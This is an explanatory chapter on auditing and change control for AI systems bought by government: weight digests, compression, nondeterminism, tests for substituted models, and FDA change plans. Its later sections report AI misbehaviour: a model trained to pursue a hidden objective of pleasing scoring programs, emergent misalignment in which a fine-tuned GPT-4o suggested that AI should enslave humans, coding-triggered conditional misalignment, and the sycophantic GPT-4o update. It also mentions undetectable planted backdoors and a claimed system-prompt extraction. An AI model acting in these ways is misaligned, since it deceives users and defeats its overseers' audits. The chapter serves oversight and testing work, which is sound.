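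The check fails if anyone has changed a weight or an entry in the list. The list is especially useful for large language models, whose weights often come in dozens of files, because it also reveals a missing file or one from another version. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that signs models this way.

A valid signature doesn't show that the network performs well, or even that the government approved it, since the contractor could sign the wrong file. The government can add its own signature when it approves the baseline and set the camera to load only weights that carry that signature.

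A digest can also change when the weights have not, for example when the contractor saves them in a different file format. The contractor then has to compare the two files number by number and record both digests.

### What compression changes

The weights of an 8-billion-parameter language model take up about 16 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Suppliers often compress them to 4 bits each, which reduces the size to about 4 GB and lets the model run on cheaper hardware. But 4 bits allow only 16 values, compared with 256 for the bird detector's one-byte weights, so rounding can change each weight much more. Practical methods reduce this error by choosing a separate scale for each small group of weights.

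The compressed file has a new digest, which gives no hint of how much the model's behavior has changed. Only tests can show that. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared several language models with versions compressed to 8 bits. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after compression:

| Model | General knowledge | School arithmetic | Competition mathematics |
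|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 78.2 → 77.8 | 88.4 → 87.5 | 35.6 → 35.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.9 → 71.9 | 81.8 → 79.5 | 33.3 → 32.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 62.3 | 65.4 → 61.6 | 20.4 → 15.2 |

The largest model hardly changed, while the smallest lost about a quarter of its score in competition mathematics. The size of that loss is uncertain because the compressed model got exactly the same score in all four runs, which is odd for a model set to vary its answers.

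Cai and colleagues also trained programs to distinguish text written by the compressed models from text written by the original models. The programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

Compression to 4 bits is riskier. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports that some of the answers a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B gave to programming problems were nonsense, including one that ended in a row of exclamation marks.

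An unchanged average can also hide changes in individual answers. If compression makes a model fail 2% of the questions it used to get right and pass an equal number it used to fail, its score stays the same. A contractor who wants to carry over test results from the original model should therefore compare the two models' answers question by question. The compressed file also needs its own entry in the baseline.

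### Right weights, wrong answers

An auditor can open the box that holds the bird detector's weights. The repair assistant may run on a supplier's servers, where it can give bad answers even with the correct weights if something else is wrong.

In April 2024, after users complained that Claude 3 had become worse, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that the model was a file that never changed. He said that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded that file and ran the same software, and he saw no place "where drift could happen" (reproduced in Willison, 2024).

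In August and early September 2025, users complained again, and this time Anthropic found three faults in its own infrastructure. The dates and models below come from Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident record, and from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), which summarizes the company's postmortem:

| Fault | Models and dates |
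|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for a different length of input | Sonnet 4, from 5 August to 4 September |
| Wrongly configured servers corrupted some of the text | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler fault affected the step that picks out the likeliest next words | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

The routing fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic attributed the problems to infrastructure alone, so an auditor who compared digests of the weights would presumably have found nothing wrong. By then the company was running Claude on three kinds of hardware, each with its own software.

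Anthropic's own tests also "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy controls slowed the diagnosis by limiting which conversations engineers could read.

Similar problems arose in April 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ (2026) reports that a caching fault kept erasing the model's record of its earlier reasoning. Separately, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction limiting final responses to 100 words. Anthropic had seen no harm in weeks of internal testing, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality, and it withdrew the instruction after four days.

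An audit of a hosted model therefore has to cover the whole serving stack, on every kind of hardware the supplier uses. The contractor for the repair assistant could send the same few hundred maintenance questions to each type of server every day and investigate any server type whose answers score worse than the others.

### Why the same question can get different answers

An auditor can rarely check a server that hosts a language model by asking it a question and comparing its answer, letter by letter, with an approved copy's answer. Suppliers usually set a model to choose its words partly at random, and answers can differ even with that randomness turned off.

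The cause is rounding. Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in a format called floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits, often about 16. The order of a calculation can then change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the exact sum of 0.1 and 10²⁰ would need 22 digits, so the computer drops the 0.1. In the second, the large numbers cancel before anything is lost.

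A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every word, and a server splits these additions among many small processors. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order of the additions changes. To save time, a server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the best way to split the additions depends on the size of the batch. The answer a technician gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

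The company asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with random choice turned off. It got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the next token, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The two continuations must have been almost equally likely, so a tiny rounding difference was enough to change which one the model produced.

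When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. A buyer who needs repeatable answers could require this method in the contract and pay for the extra computing.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of processors can also alter a model's responses significantly, especially when the model writes out long chains of reasoning, where an early difference affects everything after it.

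The bird detector avoids most of this because it scores one picture at a time on the same kind of board. If its mathematical library always adds numbers in the same order, every unit should give a picture exactly the same score. Auditors can store 500 pictures with their approved scores and require each unit to reproduce those scores exactly. A mismatch might reveal a wrong library or a faulty memory chip even when the digest of the weights is correct.

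### Testing which model a service runs

When Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to hosting services and to their own copies of the same models, the answers never matched exactly, even with random choice turned off. A mismatch is therefore not evidence that a supplier has substituted a cheaper model, and an auditor needs a statistical test to detect a substitution.

Gao and colleagues designed one that needs only the text of the answers and a trusted copy of the model:

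1. Send 25 prompts to the service and to the trusted copy, about ten times each, to collect 250 answers from both.
2. Count how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position.
3. Check whether answers from the same source agree with each other more than they agree with answers from the other source.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two sources many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

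At a 5% false alarm rate, the test's median detection rate across compression and similar alterations was 77.4%. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models, and it flagged 11. With a false alarm rate of 1%, fewer than one would be expected by chance. One company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The test detects that a service's answers are different but can't show whether the service is worse.

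*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper way to monitor a service over time. A language model calculates a probability for every possible token before choosing one, and some services return the highest of these probabilities. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and compare the average probabilities from different days. They tested this on 290 slightly altered versions of five models. In 91.5% of comparisons, the altered version looked more different from the original than a second sample of the original did, compared with 67.0% for the test by Gao and colleagues. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year.

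Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. No supplier confirmed any of the changes. The researchers had asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes. Two declined to give details, and two didn't reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from a new processor, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace, returned the probabilities the method needs.

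A supplier might also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents a test called IRIS that can detect this from text alone. The test prompts for random numbers, because each model's answers follow a different pattern. Suppose a supplier sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, and half of that model's answers contain a pattern that the named model never produces. Each request then has a 5% chance of exposing the substitution, so the auditor needs 59 requests for a 95% chance of catching it, by the same calculation that gave 59 birds for the camera unit.

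Real models' behavior overlaps, so the researchers tried the test on 17 models, simulating a supplier that rerouted 30% of requests. With 80 requests, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average and raised false alarms in 1.7% of cases without a substitution. These figures cover 218 of the 272 possible pairs of named and substitute models. The other 54 were too hard to distinguish, in many cases because the two models were closely related, and a cheaper model from the same family is an obvious choice for a supplier trying to save money.

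The researchers then compared real suppliers running the same public model and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to differences in compression and software. A contract that gives only a model's name therefore leaves much of the configuration unspecified.

Substitution also appears to happen in practice, at least among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 services from three resellers that claimed to offer well-known models, and eleven failed an identity test. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a match with another model's writing style is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it. A service that passes the test could also switch models later.

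A dishonest supplier can defeat most of these tests by recognizing an auditor's questions and sending only those to the correct model. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test is reliable against a determined supplier. They recommend special processors that run a program in a protected area and can issue signed evidence of the software and weights loaded there. In their trial, this reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%. The buyer must still trust the processor's maker, and the supplier must agree to use the processor. A government buyer may be able to avoid the problem by having the supplier install the model on government servers, where auditors can check the digests themselves.

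### Why nobody can read weights against a specification

After confirming that they have the approved weights, auditors conducting a PCA would normally compare the design with its description. They can do part of this with a short program. The description of version 3.0 gives the picture size, the number of layers and the number of weights in each layer, and the program can check the file against all of these. This would reveal, for example, a file from an earlier design that used smaller pictures.

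Auditors can't check what the network has learned against its documentation in the same way. An auditor could compare the old program's minimum object size with its description, but no document gives the correct value of the twelve-millionth weight, because no correct value exists. The network uses most weights to calculate intermediate values, and training determines what each of those values represents.

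The order of these values is also arbitrary. If a layer calculates 100 of them, the contractor could rearrange them in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways (100 factorial), moving the connected weights to match, and the network would give the same scores apart from rounding. Two completely different-looking files can therefore produce the same behavior, while a small difference between files can change how the network classifies a starling whose score is close to the threshold.

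### Retraining from the records

The closest equivalent to rebuilding a program is retraining the network from the recorded pictures, labels, code, settings and random seed. For the bird detector, this might take a day on one computer. The contractor has to plan for it by fixing the order of the pictures, the library versions and the order in which the computer adds numbers, and by keeping the same type of computer.

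If the new weights have the same digest as the approved ones, the auditors know that these records produced the network and that nobody edited it afterward. They can then learn about the design from the records, for instance by counting the starlings. But as with a rebuilt program, the digests would match even if the records contained a mistake, such as 500 starlings labeled "no bird", because retraining would reproduce it.

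Without this preparation, small rounding differences accumulate over thousands of training steps, and the auditors can't tell from the weights whether rounding alone caused a mismatch. The contractor could instead train five networks from different random seeds and compare their results with the delivered network's. If the five detected between 96.8% and 97.6% of the test birds and the delivered one detected 97.1%, the records would be plausible. But this comparison might not reveal an edit that made the network ignore one rare kind of bird.

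Few suppliers of large language models publish enough for an outsider to attempt this. The best case is OLMo, a family of models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, which releases the training data, code and intermediate versions along with the weights. The OLMo 3 models, released in November 2025, have up to 32 billion weights. Retraining a model of that size would cost far too much for a routine audit, but an auditor could start from one intermediate version and repeat the training up to the next. If the records divided the training into 100 stretches and someone had tampered with one, an auditor who repeated ten at random would have only a 10% chance of including it.

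### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network's intermediate values represent. For the bird detector, a researcher could record these values for thousands of pictures and look for a combination that is high whenever the background is sky. The researcher would then suppress that combination and see whether the scores for birds fell. If they did, the network would be relying on the sky, and the testers would know to try pictures of birds in front of a hangar.

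This gives auditors a fact about the design that they can compare with its description, which retraining can't do, but its coverage is limited. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced the steps by which a model reached particular answers, such as planning a rhyme before writing the line. It reported a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and each explanation applied to a single prompt. An auditor can use such a result to confirm or reject a specific suspicion, but not to certify that the network contains nothing else.

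### Blind audits

A buyer can test an inspection method by hiding a known flaw and seeing whether inspectors find it. A PCA team could plant ten errors in a set of 400 drawings and measure what share its auditors notice.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective: giving whatever answers the automatic scoring programs used in training would rate highly, even when those programs were wrong. Four teams, who were not told the objective, then had three days to investigate the model for worrying behavior. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not.

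The result supports demanding more than a question-and-answer interface when the government buys a model. But three successes are a small sample. A method that works only 37% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row. All three teams also looked for the same flaw in the same model.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al., 2026) provides a larger sample of 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior. An AI system investigated the models with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that worked only by questioning the model. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the hidden behavior into the model. The detection rate from one blind audit may therefore not apply to a flaw that arose in another way.

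In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a network can plant certain flaws that no efficient inspection can find. A clean inspection therefore can't rule out sabotage by whoever trained the network, so the government has to rely partly on controlling who trains it and with what data. The proof concerns deliberate sabotage and doesn't show that accidental flaws are equally hard to find.

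### Whether source code is really any different

An experienced auditor might object that nobody fully understands a large conventional program either. A modern aircraft has millions of lines of code, and a PCA team reads only a sample of them. Serious faults have survived in widely used programs for years despite many reviews. If auditors can sign a certificate for code they have mostly not read, it may seem unfair to demand complete understanding of a network.

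The objection is right that no audit has ever provided complete understanding, but an auditor can still draw conclusions about source code from a sample. Each section of code has a stated purpose, so an auditor can pick sections at random and check whether each does what its description requires. If 55 sections pass, the auditor has some evidence about the sections nobody read. Sampling 55 weights at random provides no such evidence about the rest of a network, because there is nothing to check each weight against.

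Auditors can also use code to follow up a question. If they want to know whether the old detection program treats starlings differently from gulls, they can search for every line that affects the score. This may take weeks, but they will know when they have finished. With the network, they can test more starlings or look for an internal pattern that responds to starlings, but neither method has a definite end.

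Finally, the PCA checks code against agreed standards, so auditors can reject unreadable code and the contractor has to rewrite it. The government can't apply that rule to trained networks without rejecting all of them.

For version 3.0, the PCA team can certify that unit 0008 contains the approved weights, that their number and arrangement match the design description, and that the unit gives the approved scores for the stored pictures. If the contractor prepared for retraining, the team can add that the recorded pictures and code produced those weights. The team would have to mark the comparison of the weights with the intended behavior as not performed and refer readers to the FCA's test results.

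## Controlling changes to a trained network

The PCA team's certificate for unit 0008 applies only until someone replaces the weights. Change control for the hand-written program depended on engineers being able to tell which functions a change might affect, and on nobody changing the program without a recorded approval. Retraining undermines the first condition in any network. The second can still hold for a camera that loads only signed files, but a buyer often can't rely on it for a language model that runs on a supplier's servers.

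### Why retraining affects every function

Suppose the bird detector misses swifts. In the hand-written program, a programmer could have added a rule for small, fast objects like swifts, and a reviewer could have read the rule to see what else it would catch. The network processes every picture with the same weights, so adjusting them to detect swifts can change the score of anything else.

The two-weight network shows how this happens. Suppose its weights are 0.4 for contrast and −0.2 for speed, and the unit raises an alarm above 0.55. The contractor trains it once on a missed swift, with a step size of 0.1. The weights move to 0.455 and −0.035, and the scores change as follows:

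| Object | Contrast | Speed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | 1 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Gull | 2 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Insect near the lens | 1 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

The swift now sets off an alarm, but so does the insect, which played no part in the training. In practice, the contractor would also train on pictures of insects to push their scores back down. This extra training protects only the kinds of object in the training set. With 25 million weights, nobody can work out by hand which other scores have changed.

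In the bird detector, such side effects can only be missed birds or false alarms, which the tests already count. A language model uses the same weights to write code, explain a repair and decide whether to refuse a request. Training it for one of these jobs can therefore change how it does another that nobody thought to retest.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues found a case of this in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by training the finished model further on a small, specialized set of 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws. The users in the examples hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws.

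*Nature* published the work in January 2026. According to the journal's press notice, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

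They used control models to check that the insecure code was responsible. A model fine-tuned on secure code didn't show the effect. In their tests, a model trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes didn't show it either.

The 20% figure overstates how often the model misbehaved. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the researchers chose those eight questions after the fact because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

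Even a 6% rate of bad answers would matter to a configuration control board. An ECP for this training would probably have listed programming as the only affected function, so a limited retest would have covered only programming. Asking fifty questions unrelated to programming would have had about a 95% chance of producing at least one bad answer (1 − 0.94^50), but the limited-retest rule would not have required them.

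Later studies differ on how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed the effect both times. Three others showed it once.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested how training on 13 datasets, including bad financial advice and false answers, changed eight models with 4 to 70 billion weights. They measured eight kinds of behavior, such as deception and discrimination, on a scale from 0 for no change to 1 for the worst possible result. The average change ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another, and didn't clearly depend on model size. Control models trained on the same questions with good answers barely changed.

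The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Training on the insecure code had no measurable effect on how Domingues and colleagues' models answered Betley's eight questions, but those models were all smaller than the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw a consistent effect. Other training sets did affect these smaller models.

Domingues and colleagues also found that one overall score can miss changes in particular behaviors when a model is retested. The insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 even though the score on Betley's questions was zero. Among pairs of retrained models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behavior. The researchers trained each combination only once and used other language models as judges, so the individual figures are less certain than the general pattern.

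Researchers still dispute what causes emergent misalignment. One theory is that fine-tuning strengthens a "bad character" that the model had already learned to imitate, and another is that the model infers a harmful intention from the examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal values before fine-tuning could help predict how well it would answer particular questions afterward. If such predictions prove reliable, testers could use them to decide where to look for side effects.

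### Repairs that pass the tests

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training earlier. In five of the seven runs that produced the effect, they could have avoided it by stopping at a point where the model had already learned at least 90% of the coding task. To find that point, they had to test the model's unrelated behavior repeatedly during training, so early stopping doesn't remove the need for a broad retest.

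Developers can also mix safety examples into the training data. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares several methods and concludes that adding carefully selected safety examples works best. Penalizing the model for moving too far from its original behavior also reduced misalignment but prevented the model from learning some harmless tasks.

A change that appears to repair a network can leave faults that standard tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when it was told to put its answers into a programming template. Training on insecure code first and then on as many as 10,000 good examples also left some misalignment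 that coding cues could trigger.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, retrained a model on bad financial advice and then on good advice. After about 40 good examples, the model stayed well behaved even when they trained it on the bad advice again, so the correction seemed permanent. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

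A contractor that had removed some bad training examples from the repair assistant's data would need to repeat its tests with prompts in the style of those examples. If the bad examples were all filled-in maintenance forms, a test that used only conversational questions could miss a fault that remained.

### Three changes to the bird detector

Suppose the 40 delivered units now run version 3.0, and the contractor proposes three separate changes. It wants to retrain the network with pictures of swifts, use a new processor in future units because the old one is going out of production, and lower the alarm threshold from 0.55 to 0.50.

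| Change | Class under MIL-STD-973 | Retest | Does the limited-retest rule work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain with pictures of swifts | Class I | All bird groups, with two new ones for swifts, and the false alarm test | No |
| New processor, same weights | Class II if it is interchangeable and gives the same scores; otherwise probably Class I | Stored pictures, speed, heat and cold | Mostly |
| Threshold of 0.50 | Class I | False alarm test, and storage if the program saves more pictures | Yes |

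Retraining is Class I here because the bases have to reload their units. If the contractor controlled the design and used the new weights only in future units, it wouldn't need an ECP as long as the program still met its specification. But the contractor could find that out only by repeating the tests. Engineers therefore need the retest results before they can classify retraining, whereas with a hand-written program they classify the change first and then choose the retest. For this reason, the contract should treat every new set of weights as Class I unless the government has agreed otherwise.

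With swifts added, the test has six groups of 300 birds, or 1,800 in all, up from the original four groups. A network that detected 98% of every kind would have about a 38% chance of passing all six, compared with 52% for four. To keep the same chance of passing, the contractor has to improve the network as the list of birds grows.

In *Acquiring Maintainable AI-Enabled Systems*, Army officers Cruickshank and Kohtz (2023) instead treat retraining as routine maintenance that soldiers could perform from a guide, because it changes the weights but not the code. A detector of ground vehicles might need retraining whenever a unit moved from countryside to a city, possibly several times in one operation. A 90-day board decision would come too late. But unlike ordinary maintenance, which restores a product to its approved configuration, retraining creates a new configuration that nobody has tested.

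The new processor is a simpler case because the contractor can measure its effect on every score. Suppose the contractor runs the network on 10,000 stored pictures with both the old and new processors. The scores differ by at most 0.002, and only 12 pictures have scores within 0.002 of the threshold. The new processor can't have changed the result for any of the other 9,988. Engineers can examine the 12 and then test what else a processor affects, such as how many pictures it handles each second. Scores for pictures outside the stored set could still change by more than 0.002.

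If the new processor needs the weights in a different numerical format, the contractor has to convert them and treat the result as a new file. A new image sensor would be even riskier because it would alter every picture the network receives. Cruickshank and Kohtz warn that changing hardware such as sensors can greatly affect a model's performance.

The reasoning used for version 2.5 still applies to the new threshold, because the network gives every picture the same score as before. The contractor can count the extra alarms from a log of old scores without running the network again. If a lower threshold would solve the problem, the board should prefer it to retraining because its effects are much easier to predict.

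### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o passed the company's normal checks but made the model in ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem.

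That account attributes the fault to too much emphasis on short-term user feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) adds much of what a configuration control board would want to know.

OpenAI's update combined several adjustments, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One adjustment rewarded the model during training for answers that earned a thumbs-up from users. Each adjustment had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

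OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new model with those of other users. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings, so a model trained to earn approval was likely to do well in it. An independent check would have measured something that the training had not rewarded.

OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it. A functional configuration audit team that traced each requirement to its evidence would have found no evidence listed for this one.

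Some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, although they hadn't specifically identified sycophancy. OpenAI considered delaying the release over these reports but went ahead because users had liked the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Because it had kept that version, OpenAI could withdraw the update without first finding the cause of the misbehavior.

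OpenAI afterward promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when it couldn't measure them precisely. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

The first account doesn't mention the testers' doubts or the A/B test. Anyone who relied on it would have learned that OpenAI had misjudged user feedback, but not that the company had received a warning and overruled it.

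### An unauthorized change to Grok

OpenAI's update went through an approval process, but at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without approval. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to a company statement quoted by VentureBeat. Grok then repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa.

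xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but someone had circumvented it. The company did not publicly identify the person, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. It had blamed an unapproved prompt change once before, in February, when Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recounts.

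A review doesn't protect a baseline if one employee can bypass it. An audit of the weights would also have missed the change, because it didn't require altering them.

xAI promised new measures to stop employees from altering prompts without review, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Publication lets outsiders compare one version with the next. But it can't show that the servers are using the published text, and a person who bypasses the review might bypass publication as well. A stronger control would be for the servers to reject any prompt whose digest is missing from a signed list of approved ones, with the approver and the installer being different people.

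Authorization alone doesn't make a prompt safe. *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (NPR, 2025) reports that xAI removed a directive from Grok's prompt in July 2025 after the chatbot produced toxic posts. The board therefore needs test results as well as a signature for a new prompt.

### Keeping records for a hosted model

The status records show what each of the 40 camera units contains. A hosted model has no serial number that a customer can see, and its name may not identify a version.

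Some suppliers offer dated versions of their models. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, specify that they used GPT-4o-2024-08-06, so another researcher can request the same version while OpenAI still offers it. A supplier may also offer a general name that always points to its current version. When the supplier releases a new version, the customer's software keeps using the same name but starts receiving answers from a different model. Similarly, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year without changing the model's name.

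Staged releases add to the uncertainty because customers can receive different versions on the same day. OpenAI's dates make it possible to reconstruct roughly what a person who chose GPT-4o in ChatGPT was using:

| Dates in April 2025 | Model | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 24th | Earlier version, or the new one for a few people in the A/B test | Unpublished |
| 24th–25th | Either version, depending on the progress of the release | Unpublished |
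| 26th to late on the 27th | New version | Unpublished |
| Late on the 27th to the 28th | New version | Changed to reduce sycophancy |
| 28th–29th | Either version, depending on the progress of the rollback | Not stated |

A user who had saved an answer from 26 April could therefore be fairly sure which model had produced it. For an answer from 25 April, the user would need OpenAI's own logs to find out. Even dating the change this closely depends on a detailed account that OpenAI published because the update had failed. OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information.

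Outsiders could learn less about the prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have manipulated the model into outputting its system prompt before and after the rollback, then compared the two texts. An investigator would need OpenAI's records to confirm those texts, since a model can output an inaccurate or invented version of its prompt.

Suppose the repair assistant tells a technician to open a camera without disconnecting the power, and the technician gets a shock. To find out why, an investigator would need the following for that answer:

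| Record | Who can keep it |
|---|---|
| Question, answer and exact time | Air base |
| System prompt, tools and manual revision | Contractor |
| Model version and settings requested | Contractor |
| Model version and filters actually used | Supplier |
| Type of server and its software | Supplier |

The contract should require the supplier to attach to each answer an identifier that covers everything in the last two rows, and to keep the underlying records for a stated period. Without the identifier, the contractor could use regular monitoring, such as the method Chauvin and colleagues tested, to estimate when a service had changed, but could not determine what had changed.

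The investigator may also want to ask the question again. Once the supplier retires the version, outsiders cannot do this unless the weights are public. For a safety-related use, the government could require the supplier to keep each version and its serving software working for several years. Repeating the question might still give a different answer, so the original log remains the best evidence of what the technician read.

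### Retesting everything after every change

If engineers can't tell what a change will affect, the contractor could repeat every test after each change. Programmers call such a collection of tests a regression suite because it checks whether anything has gotten worse. The bird detector's suite could run the detector on thousands of stored pictures in minutes, and the contractor could do the slow count of live birds only for versions that pass.

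A large suite will raise false warnings. Suppose the repair assistant's suite has 200 checks, each with a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a decline. A version exactly as good as the old one would still fail about ten of them. The contractor can repeat the failed checks with new questions, which would leave about one false warning in every two releases. If the contractor instead ignores a few failures each time, it will eventually miss a real decline.

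The tests also become less useful if the contractor keeps adjusting the network until it passes them, because the network may improve on the test pictures without improving at a real runway. To limit this, the government can keep some pictures secret and replace them after a few releases.

Even a well-kept suite can find only the kinds of fault that someone has written tests for. OpenAI had many tests but no release test for sycophancy, and Dubiński and colleagues' model passed the standard questions because none of them resembled its bad training examples. A full regression suite therefore works well for the bird detector, which has a single job, but protects a general model much less.

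### Approving the procedure in advance

A full retest gives the board more information about a change but doesn't shorten its decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can speed up changes to medical devices by authorizing them in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without another review.

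FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts, which the camera contractor could adapt for retraining:

| Part | What the FDA expects | Example for the bird detector |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned and the performance they must achieve | Add up to five kinds of bird, with the same architecture, picture size and threshold |
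| Modification protocol | Methods for handling data, retraining, testing and updating, with pass marks set in advance | Use the approved training code, allow at most 8 misses in each group of 300, and install at one base first |
| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks | More swifts detected, but other scores may change, so repeat every test |

The plan can cover both manual and automatic updates. The FDA recommends that the test data be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. It also wants the labeling to disclose that the device has a plan, describe changes as the manufacturer makes them, and explain how users will learn of them. The FDA's August 2025 edition has the same title.

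If a retrained model misses a pass mark in the plan, or the manufacturer departs from the plan's protocol, the change will probably need a new review. Selling a device that deviates from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order.

This approach suits retraining because the board would review a readable protocol instead of 25 million new numbers that it can't judge. From the protocol, it can judge whether the contractor will collect suitable pictures and test the retrained network properly. The approach could also allow retraining as often as Cruickshank and Kohtz expect, provided the protocol's tests were short enough to run in the field.

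The plan needs to limit how many times the contractor can retrain and retest the network. A network that detects only 95% of swifts at dusk has about a 3.4% chance of passing that group's test by luck. If the contractor retrains it ten times without improving it and tests each version on new birds, the chance that at least one passes is about 29%. The plan could allow two attempts and require a new ECP after that.

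Small declines can also add up. If the limit allows each version to be half a percentage point worse than the last, a network that starts at 98% could fall to 95.5% after five updates. The contractor should compare each version with the one the board originally approved. US law has a similar safeguard for medical devices. A manufacturer that seeks clearance by comparing its device with an existing one must use the existing device as it was before any changes made under that device's change plan.

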